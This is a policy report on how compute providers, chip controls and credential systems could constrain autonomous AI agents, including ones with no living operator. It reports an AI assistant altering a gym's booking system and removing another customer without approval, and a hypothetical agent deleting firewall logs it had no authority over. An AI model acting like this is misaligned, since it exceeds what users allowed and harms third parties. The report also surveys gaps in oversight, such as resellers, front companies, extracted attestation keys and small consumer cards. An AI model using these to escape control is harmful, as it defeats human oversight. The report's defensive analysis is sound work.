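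1. Identify the customer. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect a name, address, email address, phone number, payment information and IP address, as the law firm Clifford Chance's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) explains. It would also have to verify the customer's identity.
2. Find the real owner. If the customer is a company, the provider looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it.
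3. Watch usage. The provider compares what the customer does with what it said it would do.
4. Report. Under the proposal, a provider would tell the Commerce Department when it knew that a foreign customer could use its servers to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.
5. Refuse or suspend. After an investigation, the Secretary of Commerce could order providers to block or restrict the accounts of a particular foreign person, or of customers from a whole country.

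The proposal also covered resellers, because a hacker can rent from a foreign company that itself rents from an American one. US providers would have had to take responsibility for their foreign resellers' checks and certify them every year, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*.

An agent with no operator may be using an account that someone opened properly before dying, and it can go on paying the bills. A check at sign-up would never catch this, but a yearly check that requires a living person to appear on camera probably would. The presidential order behind the proposal covers existing accounts as well as new ones.

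### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

A provider knows which chips a customer rents, for how long and how they are connected. It can usually also measure how hard the chips are working, how much data moves between servers and which outside addresses the servers contact. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can use such information to estimate how much computing a customer has done and whether it was for training a model or running one. The paper proposes that providers secure their own systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules against violators.

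Providers can tell training from inference because training keeps the chips busy for weeks and sends far more data between servers. It is much harder to tell an autonomous agent from other inference, because a small company's customer-service program may run the same open-weight model on the same kind of server at all hours. An agent may contact more outside websites, but so does a price-comparison program. Usage data can therefore give a provider reason to question a customer, but rarely enough reason to cut the customer off. The identity records are more useful after an outsider complains about an agent, because the provider can then match the agent's address to an account and a name.

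### Where the US rules stand

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require providers to check customers who rent more than a threshold amount of computing power. The government would adjust this threshold over time, build up the staff to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt similar ones. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to cover only developers of the most advanced models.

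The Commerce Department's proposal followed in January 2024 and combined instructions from two presidents. A January 2021 order asked for identity checks on foreign customers, to hinder hackers who rent American servers and quickly switch to new ones. An October 2023 order added the reports on AI training and the duties for resellers.

The newer parts of the proposal lost their legal basis when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. A White House notice from March 2025 records the revocation but still lists the 2021 order among the measures in effect, so the department could still finish the identity checks. The proposal seems to be dormant, though the evidence is weak. ST&R's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of the department's 2026 agenda, doesn't include the rule among those planned, completed or withdrawn, but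 it covers only rules that affect international trade.

Congress has concentrated on a gap in export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but not the renting of computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export. A Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy.

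The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate such access directly. Senator Dave McCormick's office announced the Senate version in December 2025 in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House passed its own version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill, although an earlier version had stalled in the Senate.

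The Act would leave the department to decide which chips, countries and uses to cover, and would not restrict anyone until it did. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank that supports the bill, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Another bill, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

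The Commerce Department then acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, controls the chips and still doesn't treat renting as an export. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts to serve such companies later also needs a licence. One that was already serving them has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

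This rule makes data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. It puts a version of step 2 into force, but only to find customers from particular countries.

India has gone further with identity checks. Since 2022, its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has required data centres and cloud companies to keep every customer's reason for renting and validated name, address and ownership details for at least five years. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations but doesn't make cloud companies identify their customers.

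### Whether the rules would catch an agent

Thresholds for training are far too high to catch an agent. The 2023 order provisionally set its line at 10^26 operations. The most a server can do in a year is

operations = chips × operations per second × 31.5 million seconds

A server with eight H100s performs about 8,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 2.5 × 10^23 in a year, which is 1/400 of the 10^26 threshold. In the same time, a server with eight B300s would fall short by a factor of about 90 at 8-bit precision and about 26 at its peak 4-bit speed.

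A working agent is far below these peaks. At 111 tokens a second and about 355 billion operations per token, an agent using Kimi K3 would perform 1.2 × 10^21 operations in a year of continuous writing. About 80,000 such agents would together reach 10^26 operations in a year. Reading new text might triple or quadruple each agent's total, but inference doesn't count towards a training threshold.

The November 2026 rule covers running models as well as training them. It defines significant computing power as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Eight H100s, at about 15,800 units each, reach 1% of the threshold, and eight B300s, at about 60,000 each,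 reach 4%.

The limit corresponds to about 200 B300 chips, or 25 servers. Each server could run K3 with 16 simultaneous requests of 128,000 tokens, so together they could run 400 long-running agents, or many more with a smaller model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit just by spreading servers across several linked buildings.

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers | Effect on one agent on an eight-chip server |
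|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks proposed in 2024 | Apparently dormant | Foreign customers of US providers and their resellers | Would identify a foreign operator |
| Training reports proposed in 2024 | Legal basis revoked in January 2025 | Foreign customers training large models | None |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House; before the Senate in July 2026 | Foreign users, with details left to the Commerce Department | Depends on later rules |
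| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | A report, if the provider suspects something and chooses to make one |
| November 2026 export rule | In force | Companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau | None: far below the threshold |

The identity checks, which applied to rentals of any size, would do the most to limit agents. They would also affect Americans somewhat, because providers would have to confirm that customers who claim to be American are. But American operators would face much lighter requirements than foreign ones, and an agent like MJ Rathbun could have had either kind of operator.

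No measure in the table covers a customer with no nationality. An AI agent without an operator has no headquarters or parent company, so a check for foreign ownership may reveal only the details of whoever first opened the account.

### Gaps

Even a rule that covered every customer would leave ways to get computing power without a proper check. A reseller may collect less information than the company that owns the machines. Small hosting companies may lack the staff to examine documents. On marketplaces where people rent out idle graphics cards, it may be unclear who counts as the provider. A front company can present genuine papers while hiding the person behind it. If someone uses a hacked machine without its owner's knowledge, there is no customer to check.

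A regulator can narrow some of these gaps more easily than others. Making large providers responsible for their resellers gives them a reason to drop careless ones. Checking who really owns a customer makes front companies more expensive to maintain, though some will still pass. Compromised machines require better computer security because identity checks won't help.

These gaps are most useful to agents built on small models, because many people who aren't cloud companies in the ordinary sense could supply a single gaming card. Far fewer businesses own the kind of server that K3 needs.

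### Whether providers could shut agents out

In 2024, AI safety researchers on an online forum argued about checking who rents computing power. They were discussing rogue agents, which act outside anyone's control and can pay their own expenses.

One side argued that it is hard to stop rogue agents from making money through crime but fairly easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. More copies need more machines, so a growing population of agents is easier to detect. The agents would also have much less computing power than the leading laboratories and would fall behind them unless the laboratories slowed down. If governments could agree on a slowdown that large, they could probably also agree to cut off rogue agents.

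The other side pointed out that many gaming cards and data-centre accelerators are already in circulation, and that nobody tracks most of them. One participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity check. Even if some countries had strict rules, others would have looser ones. Agents working in many small, separate groups might also survive if investigators found one of the groups, as some hacker networks have. Another participant worried that a serious attempt to slow AI development could be perhaps 20% less likely to succeed if powerful AIs were at large.

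The two sides were closer than they sounded. Even the participant who argued hardest that agents would survive thought that the world could deny them most of the chip supply, and that their position would worsen as governments handled new chips more carefully. Neither side's argument depended on rogue agents matching a well-funded company. They disagreed mainly about whether a concerted effort could reduce the number of agents to zero, and those who doubted it have the better argument. Limits can still do a great deal of good by keeping agents few and small.

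Hardware and models have changed since then, mostly in the agents' favour. One participant guessed that the weights of a dangerous model might take 5 TB at 4 bits and need several servers. K3's weights take less than a third of that space and fit on one server. Small models can now do useful work on machines that nobody has to rent. But the shortage of accelerators makes it easier for providers to insist on identity checks, because a provider that can't meet demand loses little revenue by turning away someone who won't show identification.

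### What stricter checks would cost

Some of the companies and others who commented on the 2021 plan doubted that checks would work, because capable hackers know how to avoid them. This is a serious objection to using checks to prevent attacks, and how serious depends partly on the quality of forged documents. But a check that only some hackers can beat still raises costs for the rest, and a self-funding agent has to pay those costs out of its earnings.

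Privacy is harder to protect, because the records that let investigators trace an agent could also be stolen or misused, exposing ordinary customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that data protection law either didn't protect the information it wanted or allowed an exemption. That answers the legal question, but customers' details could still leak. Providers could delete the documents after checking them, as Yoti does for Anthropic's age checks, but then the check would no longer help investigators trace anyone.

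Many commenters also expected compliance to be expensive. The department proposed standards that would vary with a provider's size and risks, and exemptions for providers with good programmes against abuse. Some commenters opposed any exemptions, saying they would go against the rule's purpose. That objection has some merit, but a uniform rule would favour the largest cloud companies, which can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers.

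Foreign customers may also leave. Commenters warned that the power to block accounts would send business to providers outside the United States, and the department could only promise to keep the costs down. If other countries adopted similar checks, as Egan and Heim recommend, customers would have less reason to move.

The hardest choice is how to treat small customers. Egan and Heim would protect students and start-ups by checking only those who use a great deal of computing power, but any threshold high enough to exempt every start-up would also exempt an agent running on one server. A threshold based on memory would suit agents better than one based on operations. For example, a provider could ask for full identification from anyone renting more than 1,000 GB of accelerator memory at a time across all their machines. This would cover anyone running K3 entirely in accelerator memory, but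 not a student with a single card. It would also miss every agent that runs on a single card, and a threshold low enough to include those agents would require identification from nearly everyone who rents an accelerator.

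## Putting controls into the chips themselves

Checks on customers don't apply to an operator who owns the hardware. A control inside the chip could still limit that operator, because it stays with the chip. Researchers have designed chips that reveal their approximate location, stop working without a current licence, can't be connected into a large cluster, or prove which program they are running. Most of these designs are meant to counter smuggling or to limit the large clusters that train new models. Even if they work well for those purposes, they may barely affect an agent, which may need only one server.

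### Measuring where a chip is

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message. Brass and Aarne (2024) describe the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer sealed inside it, and sends the result back.
3. The server verifies the signature and converts the time taken into a maximum distance.

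Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Each millisecond the chip spends signing also adds 100 km to the possible distance.

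How useful the result is depends on geography. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 15 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or anywhere farther north. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that answers a server there within 2 milliseconds could still be in China. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify a city but not a building.

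A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server that queried it, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy or that the owner delayed it on purpose. An owner therefore can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore, though the reverse is easy. For this reason, regulators have to ask owners to show that their chips are somewhere permitted, and treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to investigate.

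The location check depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracts the key, a computer near the landmark server can answer for a chip on another continent.

A location check is mainly useful for tracing an agent. If a smuggler has moved a server, the original sales records point to the wrong country, and the check can reveal the mismatch. But it doesn't reveal what the chip is running, so an agent in an approved data centre will always pass.

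### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia long resisted such controls. Its chief security officer, Reber (2025), argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in off switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He accepted optional software that customers control, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced stricter oversight of how customers deploy and use its technology. Neoclouds outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) will have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software uses server readings and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track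 GPU Locations* (2026).

The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a small share of Nvidia's total, since by Epoch AI's count the company had sold about 3.5 million GB200s and GB300s alone by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is now part of the annual defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote the same week. The bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a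 century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The package would also require a licence for remote access to AI chips, which the Commerce Department's November rule did not require.

A detailed version of the Act appears in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Michigan congressman offered in June. Negotiators may have changed details since. Exporters would have to secure each advanced chip they send abroad with a "chip security mechanism", which could be:

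- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from a trusted company, normally one with headquarters in the United States, that all the chips are accounted for
- a location check with a landmark server
- another method that the Commerce Department considers good enough

An exporter might therefore comply without changing the chip. The department would have a year to issue its final rule. It could later require stronger mechanisms, but that could take about four years under the deadlines.

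Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an earlier draft of the Act calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a dishonest owner could prepare for a visit. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits to prevent this kind of preparation.

The government plans to do little of the checking itself. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimates that its work under the Act would take ten full-time employees and $12 million through 2031. Exporters and data centres would have to supply most of the information.

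The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says people from Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's own tool makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for approximate locations.

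The Act would do little to stop an agent. Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require an off switch, a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area, or any physical change to the hardware. It also does not cover chips inside the United States, where most of the world's newer AI computing power is.

Even this mild approach could cost American companies sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, but Nvidia denied building any. A year later, Beijing called the Act and two related bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Buyers who distrust American chips may choose Chinese ones, over which the United States would have no control. Huizenga's text lets the department waive the requirements if they overburden American companies facing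 foreign competition.

### Licences that run out

A licence could do what a location check can't: stop a chip on private property without anyone entering the building. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, and Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describe licences that work even for a chip with no internet connection:

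1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to an issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a government.
2. The issuer checks the owner and signs a licence that only this chip can use.
3. The owner loads the licence, and the chip verifies the signature.
4. The chip counts down the time or the amount of computing that the licence allows, then stops or slows until it receives a new one.

The issuer can stop an agent by not renewing the licence for the chip the agent is using, but it first has to learn which chip that is and then wait for the licence to expire. If licences last 30 days and expire at different times, the average wait is 15 days, whereas a cloud company can end a rental in minutes.

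A licence meant to limit agents has to count time, because one that counts operations would hardly affect them. Kimi K3 performs about 39 trillion operations a second when it writes for one user, while a server with eight B300s can perform 120,000 trillion a second at its peak 4-bit speed. If a licence allowed as many operations as the server can perform in one day at that speed, the allowance would last the agent more than eight years. Reading new text might quadruple the work, but the allowance would still last two years.

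Tampering is a problem because the owner has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to work on it. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and miners later found ways to remove it from others. Data-centre chips have stronger protection because they only load firmware (built-in software) signed by the manufacturer. But one serious flaw could let owners remove the controls from every chip of the same design.

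The issuer would also have enormous power. A government could use that power to shut down a rival country's hospitals or a company it disliked, and a hacker who stole the signing key could license any chip. Requiring several organisations to sign each licence would make both abuses harder.

Longer licences limit the damage if the issuer's computers fail, but they also delay a deliberate shutdown. If the computers failed for a week, almost a quarter of chips with 30-day licences would stop, while all chips with one-day licences would stop by the next day.

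### Limits on connections between chips

Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Kulp and colleagues propose preventing this with a "fixed set". Each chip would store the identities of a small group of other chips, exchange data with them at full speed, and block fast connections to any chip outside the group.

The United States has already tried a cruder limit on connections between chips. Its 2022 export rules restricted powerful chips with fast links, so Nvidia made the H800 for China, a version of the H100 with slower links. DeepSeek adapted its software to the slower links and trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Commerce Department dropped link speed from its criteria for restricting chips in October 2023.

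A fixed set would be harder to work around than slower links, but it would barely restrict inference. Eight B300s can hold K3 and run 16 agents with prompts of 128,000 tokens. A limit of eight chips per group would not slow those agents, and an operator who wanted 1,600 agents could buy 100 groups. Agents in different groups can exchange messages as ordinary text, which needs no fast link.

Reducing the group to four B300s would leave 1,152 GB of memory, too little for K3's 1,561 GB of weights. The operator could use a more compressed copy, like the 817 GB one that ran on four Macs, or split the model between two groups. Running a split model requires sending little data between the groups. Chen and colleagues measured 13 KB per token with a 30-billion-parameter model, which comes to 1.3 MB a second at 100 tokens a second. Training that 30-billion-parameter model across two groups in the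 usual way would require exchanging about 60 GB after every batch of text, because each weight needs its own adjustment.

Limits on connections may also become less effective at restricting training. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on eight separate groups of machines that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of model quality.

### Proving what a chip is running

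In remote attestation, the processor calculates a short fingerprint of the software it loads when the machine starts. To verify the program, an outsider sends a random number, which prevents the machine from reusing an old answer. The processor signs the number and the fingerprint with its sealed key, and the outsider compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported this since the H100.

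A data centre could use attestation to admit only approved software, such as a version that keeps records or stops when its operator's permission expires. The fingerprint alone reveals as little about an agent as a cloud company's usage data does. If the harness runs on another computer, the accelerator may hold only vLLM and K3's weights, and an ordinary attestation doesn't include the prompts.

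Physical access is a weakness here too. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. With these keys, a machine's owner could pretend that software was running inside sealed hardware. The attack also undermined Nvidia's accelerator attestation, which relies partly on the server's main processor.

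*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design, called FlexHEG, that would address tampering and enforce a wider range of rules. It adds a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors the data entering and leaving the accelerator. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and can disable them if it detects an attempt to open it. The guarantee processor checks each job against a set of rules and can block the job or produce a signed record of it. The people in charge can update the rules without replacing the hardware.

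In principle, one such rule could require a named operator to approve each model every day. An agent whose operator had died would then stop within a day, even on a private machine. Recognising a harmful agent by its data would be much harder, because the guarantee processor would have to interpret the agent's text and tool requests and decide whether to let them through.

FlexHEG is a design, not a commercial product. Its rules can be changed, which makes it useful but also lets whoever controls the updates spy on customers or shut them down. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open to inspection, and several parties could share control of updates. More code also creates more room for mistakes, and a guarantee processor with access to all of an accelerator's data would be a very attractive target for hackers.

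### Chips that no scheme covers

Manufacturers can't add a sealed enclosure or a new processor to chips they have already sold. They can offer new firmware, but an owner who doesn't want the controls can decline to install it. Export rules usually apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, and a chip already in use may never do either again.

Old chips will matter less over time. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up 38% of the total after one year and 6% after three. But that 6% could still run many agents. A government can slow training even if a few thousand chips escape its controls, but it can't prevent all unauthorised agents if it ignores even one server.

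Most schemes deliberately exclude consumer graphics cards. A single card contributes very little to training a large model, and tracking them would intrude on millions of gamers who have nothing to do with AI development. Huizenga's definition covers only products that companies design or market for data centres, so it leaves out the gaming card that can run a capable 27-billion-parameter agent and the Macs that ran K3.

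### Registering and capping private clusters

A register of chips would help investigators even if the chips contained no controls. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every exported chip. Rehman wants to make this record-keeping compulsory, partly because the records could later help countries verify a treaty.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes tracking who owns data-centre chips and inspecting a sample of them for evidence of forbidden training. A large training run uses so many chips that inspectors would probably find some of them this way, but they would probably miss an agent that uses only eight chips.

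The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI is likely to cause human extinction, goes much further. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban private clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities under international monitoring.

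The threshold is this low to prevent secret training. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, which would take sixteen H100s about two years at half their peak 8-bit speed. If the threshold were ten times as high, a cluster at the limit could do this in ten weeks, which would give inspectors little time to find it. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, so the limit would affect almost no hobbyists.

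This proposal comes closer than the others here to limiting agents that use the largest open-weight models, but its effect depends heavily on the hardware. The table compares speeds using total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules.

| Hardware | Speed, in H100s | Memory | Above the limit? | Room for K3's published weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | 32 | 2,560 GB | Yes | Yes |
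| 8 B300s | About 30 | 2,304 GB | Yes | Yes |
| 16 H200s | 16 | 2,256 GB | No | Yes |
| 4 B300s | About 15 | 1,152 GB | No | No, but room for a compressed copy |
| 4 Macs with 512 GB each | Less than 1 | 2,048 GB | No | Yes |

An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has much more memory, so 16 of them could run K3 without exceeding the limit. The Macs also have enough memory, and their slow arithmetic keeps them far below the limit. Limiting memory as well as speed would close this gap, though it would also affect people who use such machines for film editing or scientific work.

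Enforcing any cap would require finding the clusters. Two servers, each with eight H100s, together draw up to about 20 kilowatts, which would stand out in a flat but not in a small factory. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on sales records, which are least reliable for chips that have changed hands several times.

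## Limiting what an agent can reach: networks, credentials and identity

An agent on a private server can avoid almost every control on hardware, but to do anything outside that server it still has to reach other computers and show that it has permission to use them. Its operator can limit its network access and credentials from the start. Services that deal with strangers' agents have a harder job, because they must first find out whether a visitor is an agent and who runs it.

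### Setting up an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guide with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Six steps cover most of the guide's advice for operators.

The first step is to isolate the agent. Many people run an agent on their own laptop under their own user account. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, points out that the agent can then impersonate the user and has the user's broad access. A container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs, limits the agent to what the operator puts inside. The Directorate describes an imaginary company whose customer-support agent shares a poorly divided environment with the agents for billing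 and refunds. An attacker who takes over one component of the support agent can then reach the other two agents and manipulate payments. When isolation fails, the agent's activity appears in places where it has no reason to be. An operator can test the isolation in advance by putting a harmless file outside the container and asking the agent to read it.

Most isolated agents still need a network connection, if only to reach their model. The operator should write an allowlist, a list of the destinations the agent may contact, and have a firewall outside the container block everything else. A coding agent might need only its model, the company's code repository and one software package registry. If the list is too short, the task stalls and the firewall records repeated attempts to reach the same address. A list that is too long is harder to notice, because the only sign may be a successful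 connection that the task didn't require. An allowlist controls only where data goes, so the agent can still publish private files on any allowed website where anyone can post.

NIST's post describes two common shortcuts for giving an agent access to a service, which are to give it a person's password or a long-lived API key that opens the whole service. Anyone who finds such a key can use it, and people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. A better credential works for one service, allows only what the task requires and expires soon. Someone who steals a credential at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and six months for a one-year key. Some tokens work only with a secret key that stays on the agent's machine, so a copied token is useless elsewhere. A credential used from an unfamiliar address or after the task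 has ended has probably leaked.

Narrow permissions help even when nobody steals anything. In another of the Directorate's examples, an agent that installs software updates can write to every file on the company's devices. An employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the employee has no authority over the logs. Without permission to change the logs, the agent could not have cleaned them up, whereas an instruction to leave them alone might not have stopped it.

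The operator should also require a person's approval for actions that the agent can't undo, such as deleting records, publishing or sending money. Payments need spending limits as well. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an August 2026 case in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The user had not approved either action. A request for approval would have let the user refuse, though the gym's system also seems to have given the assistant access that no customer should have.

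Human approval stops working as a check when an agent asks for it too often. A coding agent can take 200 steps on one task, and at ten seconds each, approving them all would take more than half an hour. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, warn of "prompt fatigue", where people grant permission without reading the request. They suggest using fixed rules for routine actions and asking a person only about rare or sensitive ones. Developers are also working on ways for a person to approve an agent's whole plan before it starts. If the records show that someone approved every request within a second or two, the approvals are probably worthless.

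Logs should cover every tool call, approval and use of a credential, and the Directorate recommends keeping them where the agent can't write to them. They can grow very large and repetitive, so the operator has to decide beforehand which events should trigger an alert. The best way to test a log is to compare it with records kept by another party. If a hosting company's records show an action that the agent's log doesn't, the log is incomplete. Even a complete log can fail to reveal an attack. The Directorate describes a hypothetical attacker who takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments with the agent's own rights. Every entry looks legitimate, because the log shows which credentials were used but not who was giving the orders.

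Finally, the operator needs a way to revoke the agent's access at once. The Directorate recommends a register of all agents and their keys, with services refusing any that are not on it. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), companies including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare have called for agents to have their own credentials, limited rights and revocation at machine speed. Speed matters because an agent that makes five requests a second can make 1,500 in five minutes. Some services remember an earlier approval or check only a token's signature and expiry date, so they keep accepting a token after its owner has revoked it. The operator can measure this delay by revoking a test agent's access and timing how long its requests continue to succeed. If a service is slow to respond, the agent may keep its access until the token expires,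 which is another reason to use tokens with short lifetimes.

### Following one delegated request

Suppose a user wants an agent to look through an online calendar and find a free week for a holiday. South and colleagues propose a way to grant this right that builds on two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 is behind the familiar screens that ask whether one app may use data held by another, and OpenID Connect adds proof of who the user is. The request would go as follows:

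1. The user signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token that identifies the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets an ID token of its own, which contains a unique identifier and can also describe what the agent is able to do.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens. Here it grants the right to read one calendar for one hour.
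4. The agent receives the delegation token and presents it to the calendar service.
5. The service verifies the signatures, confirms both identities and checks that the request is within the right the user granted. It then returns the calendar entries and records who asked for them.
6. After an hour the token expires. The user can revoke it sooner, and the token can include an address where services check whether this has happened.

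If the agent tries to delete an appointment, the service refuses. This holds even if an attacker has hidden an instruction to delete it in a calendar entry, a trick called prompt injection, because the decision doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But the token can't prevent the agent from reading the calendar and sending its contents to a stranger, so the operator also needs the allowlist.

South and colleagues recommend defining an agent's rights by resources, such as files and accounts, instead of tasks. A service can easily check whether an agent may open a particular calendar, but not whether opening it is part of planning a holiday. Because few users want to write formal rules, a language model could translate an instruction like "use the project folder, but not the financial records" into a precise list for the user to approve. The user may overlook errors in the translation, so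 this method works best when the list is short.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that a token for acting on someone's behalf contains two identities, the user's and the agent's. A service that receives a complaint can therefore trace the agent's action to the user, and can block the agent without locking the user out. Giving the agent the user's password would be simpler, but the service would then have only the user's identity.

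OAuth is designed to let an app keep its access while the user is offline. This is convenient for a calendar app, but it also means that an agent that can renew its own tokens can keep its access after its operator has died. A service can end that access by requiring the user to sign in again periodically, provided the agent can't sign in as the user.

Access is harder to control when agents pass work to other agents. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that OAuth assumes a person who consents at the time of the request, and a single step from one program to one service. An existing extension lets the user consent on a different device. Longer chains have no such solution yet, because no widely used token format contains a verifiable record of who passed a right to whom. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that services check the whole chain and that no agent can pass on more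 rights than it has. The holiday agent could then let a sub-agent read the calendar for ten minutes, but could not let it edit anything.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US government is helping companies put these ideas into practice. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a NIST project to show how existing standards could identify agents, limit their rights and link their actions to a person. The standards under consideration include OAuth and OpenID Connect, as well as SCIM, which can create and remove identities across many systems at once.

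The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026). That source, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, announces a talk in November and still describes the demonstration as planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the responses and accepts further comments at any time (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). (The centre now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI".) Another part of NIST asked more generally about the security of agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that the basic principles of computer security still apply to agents but need adapting.

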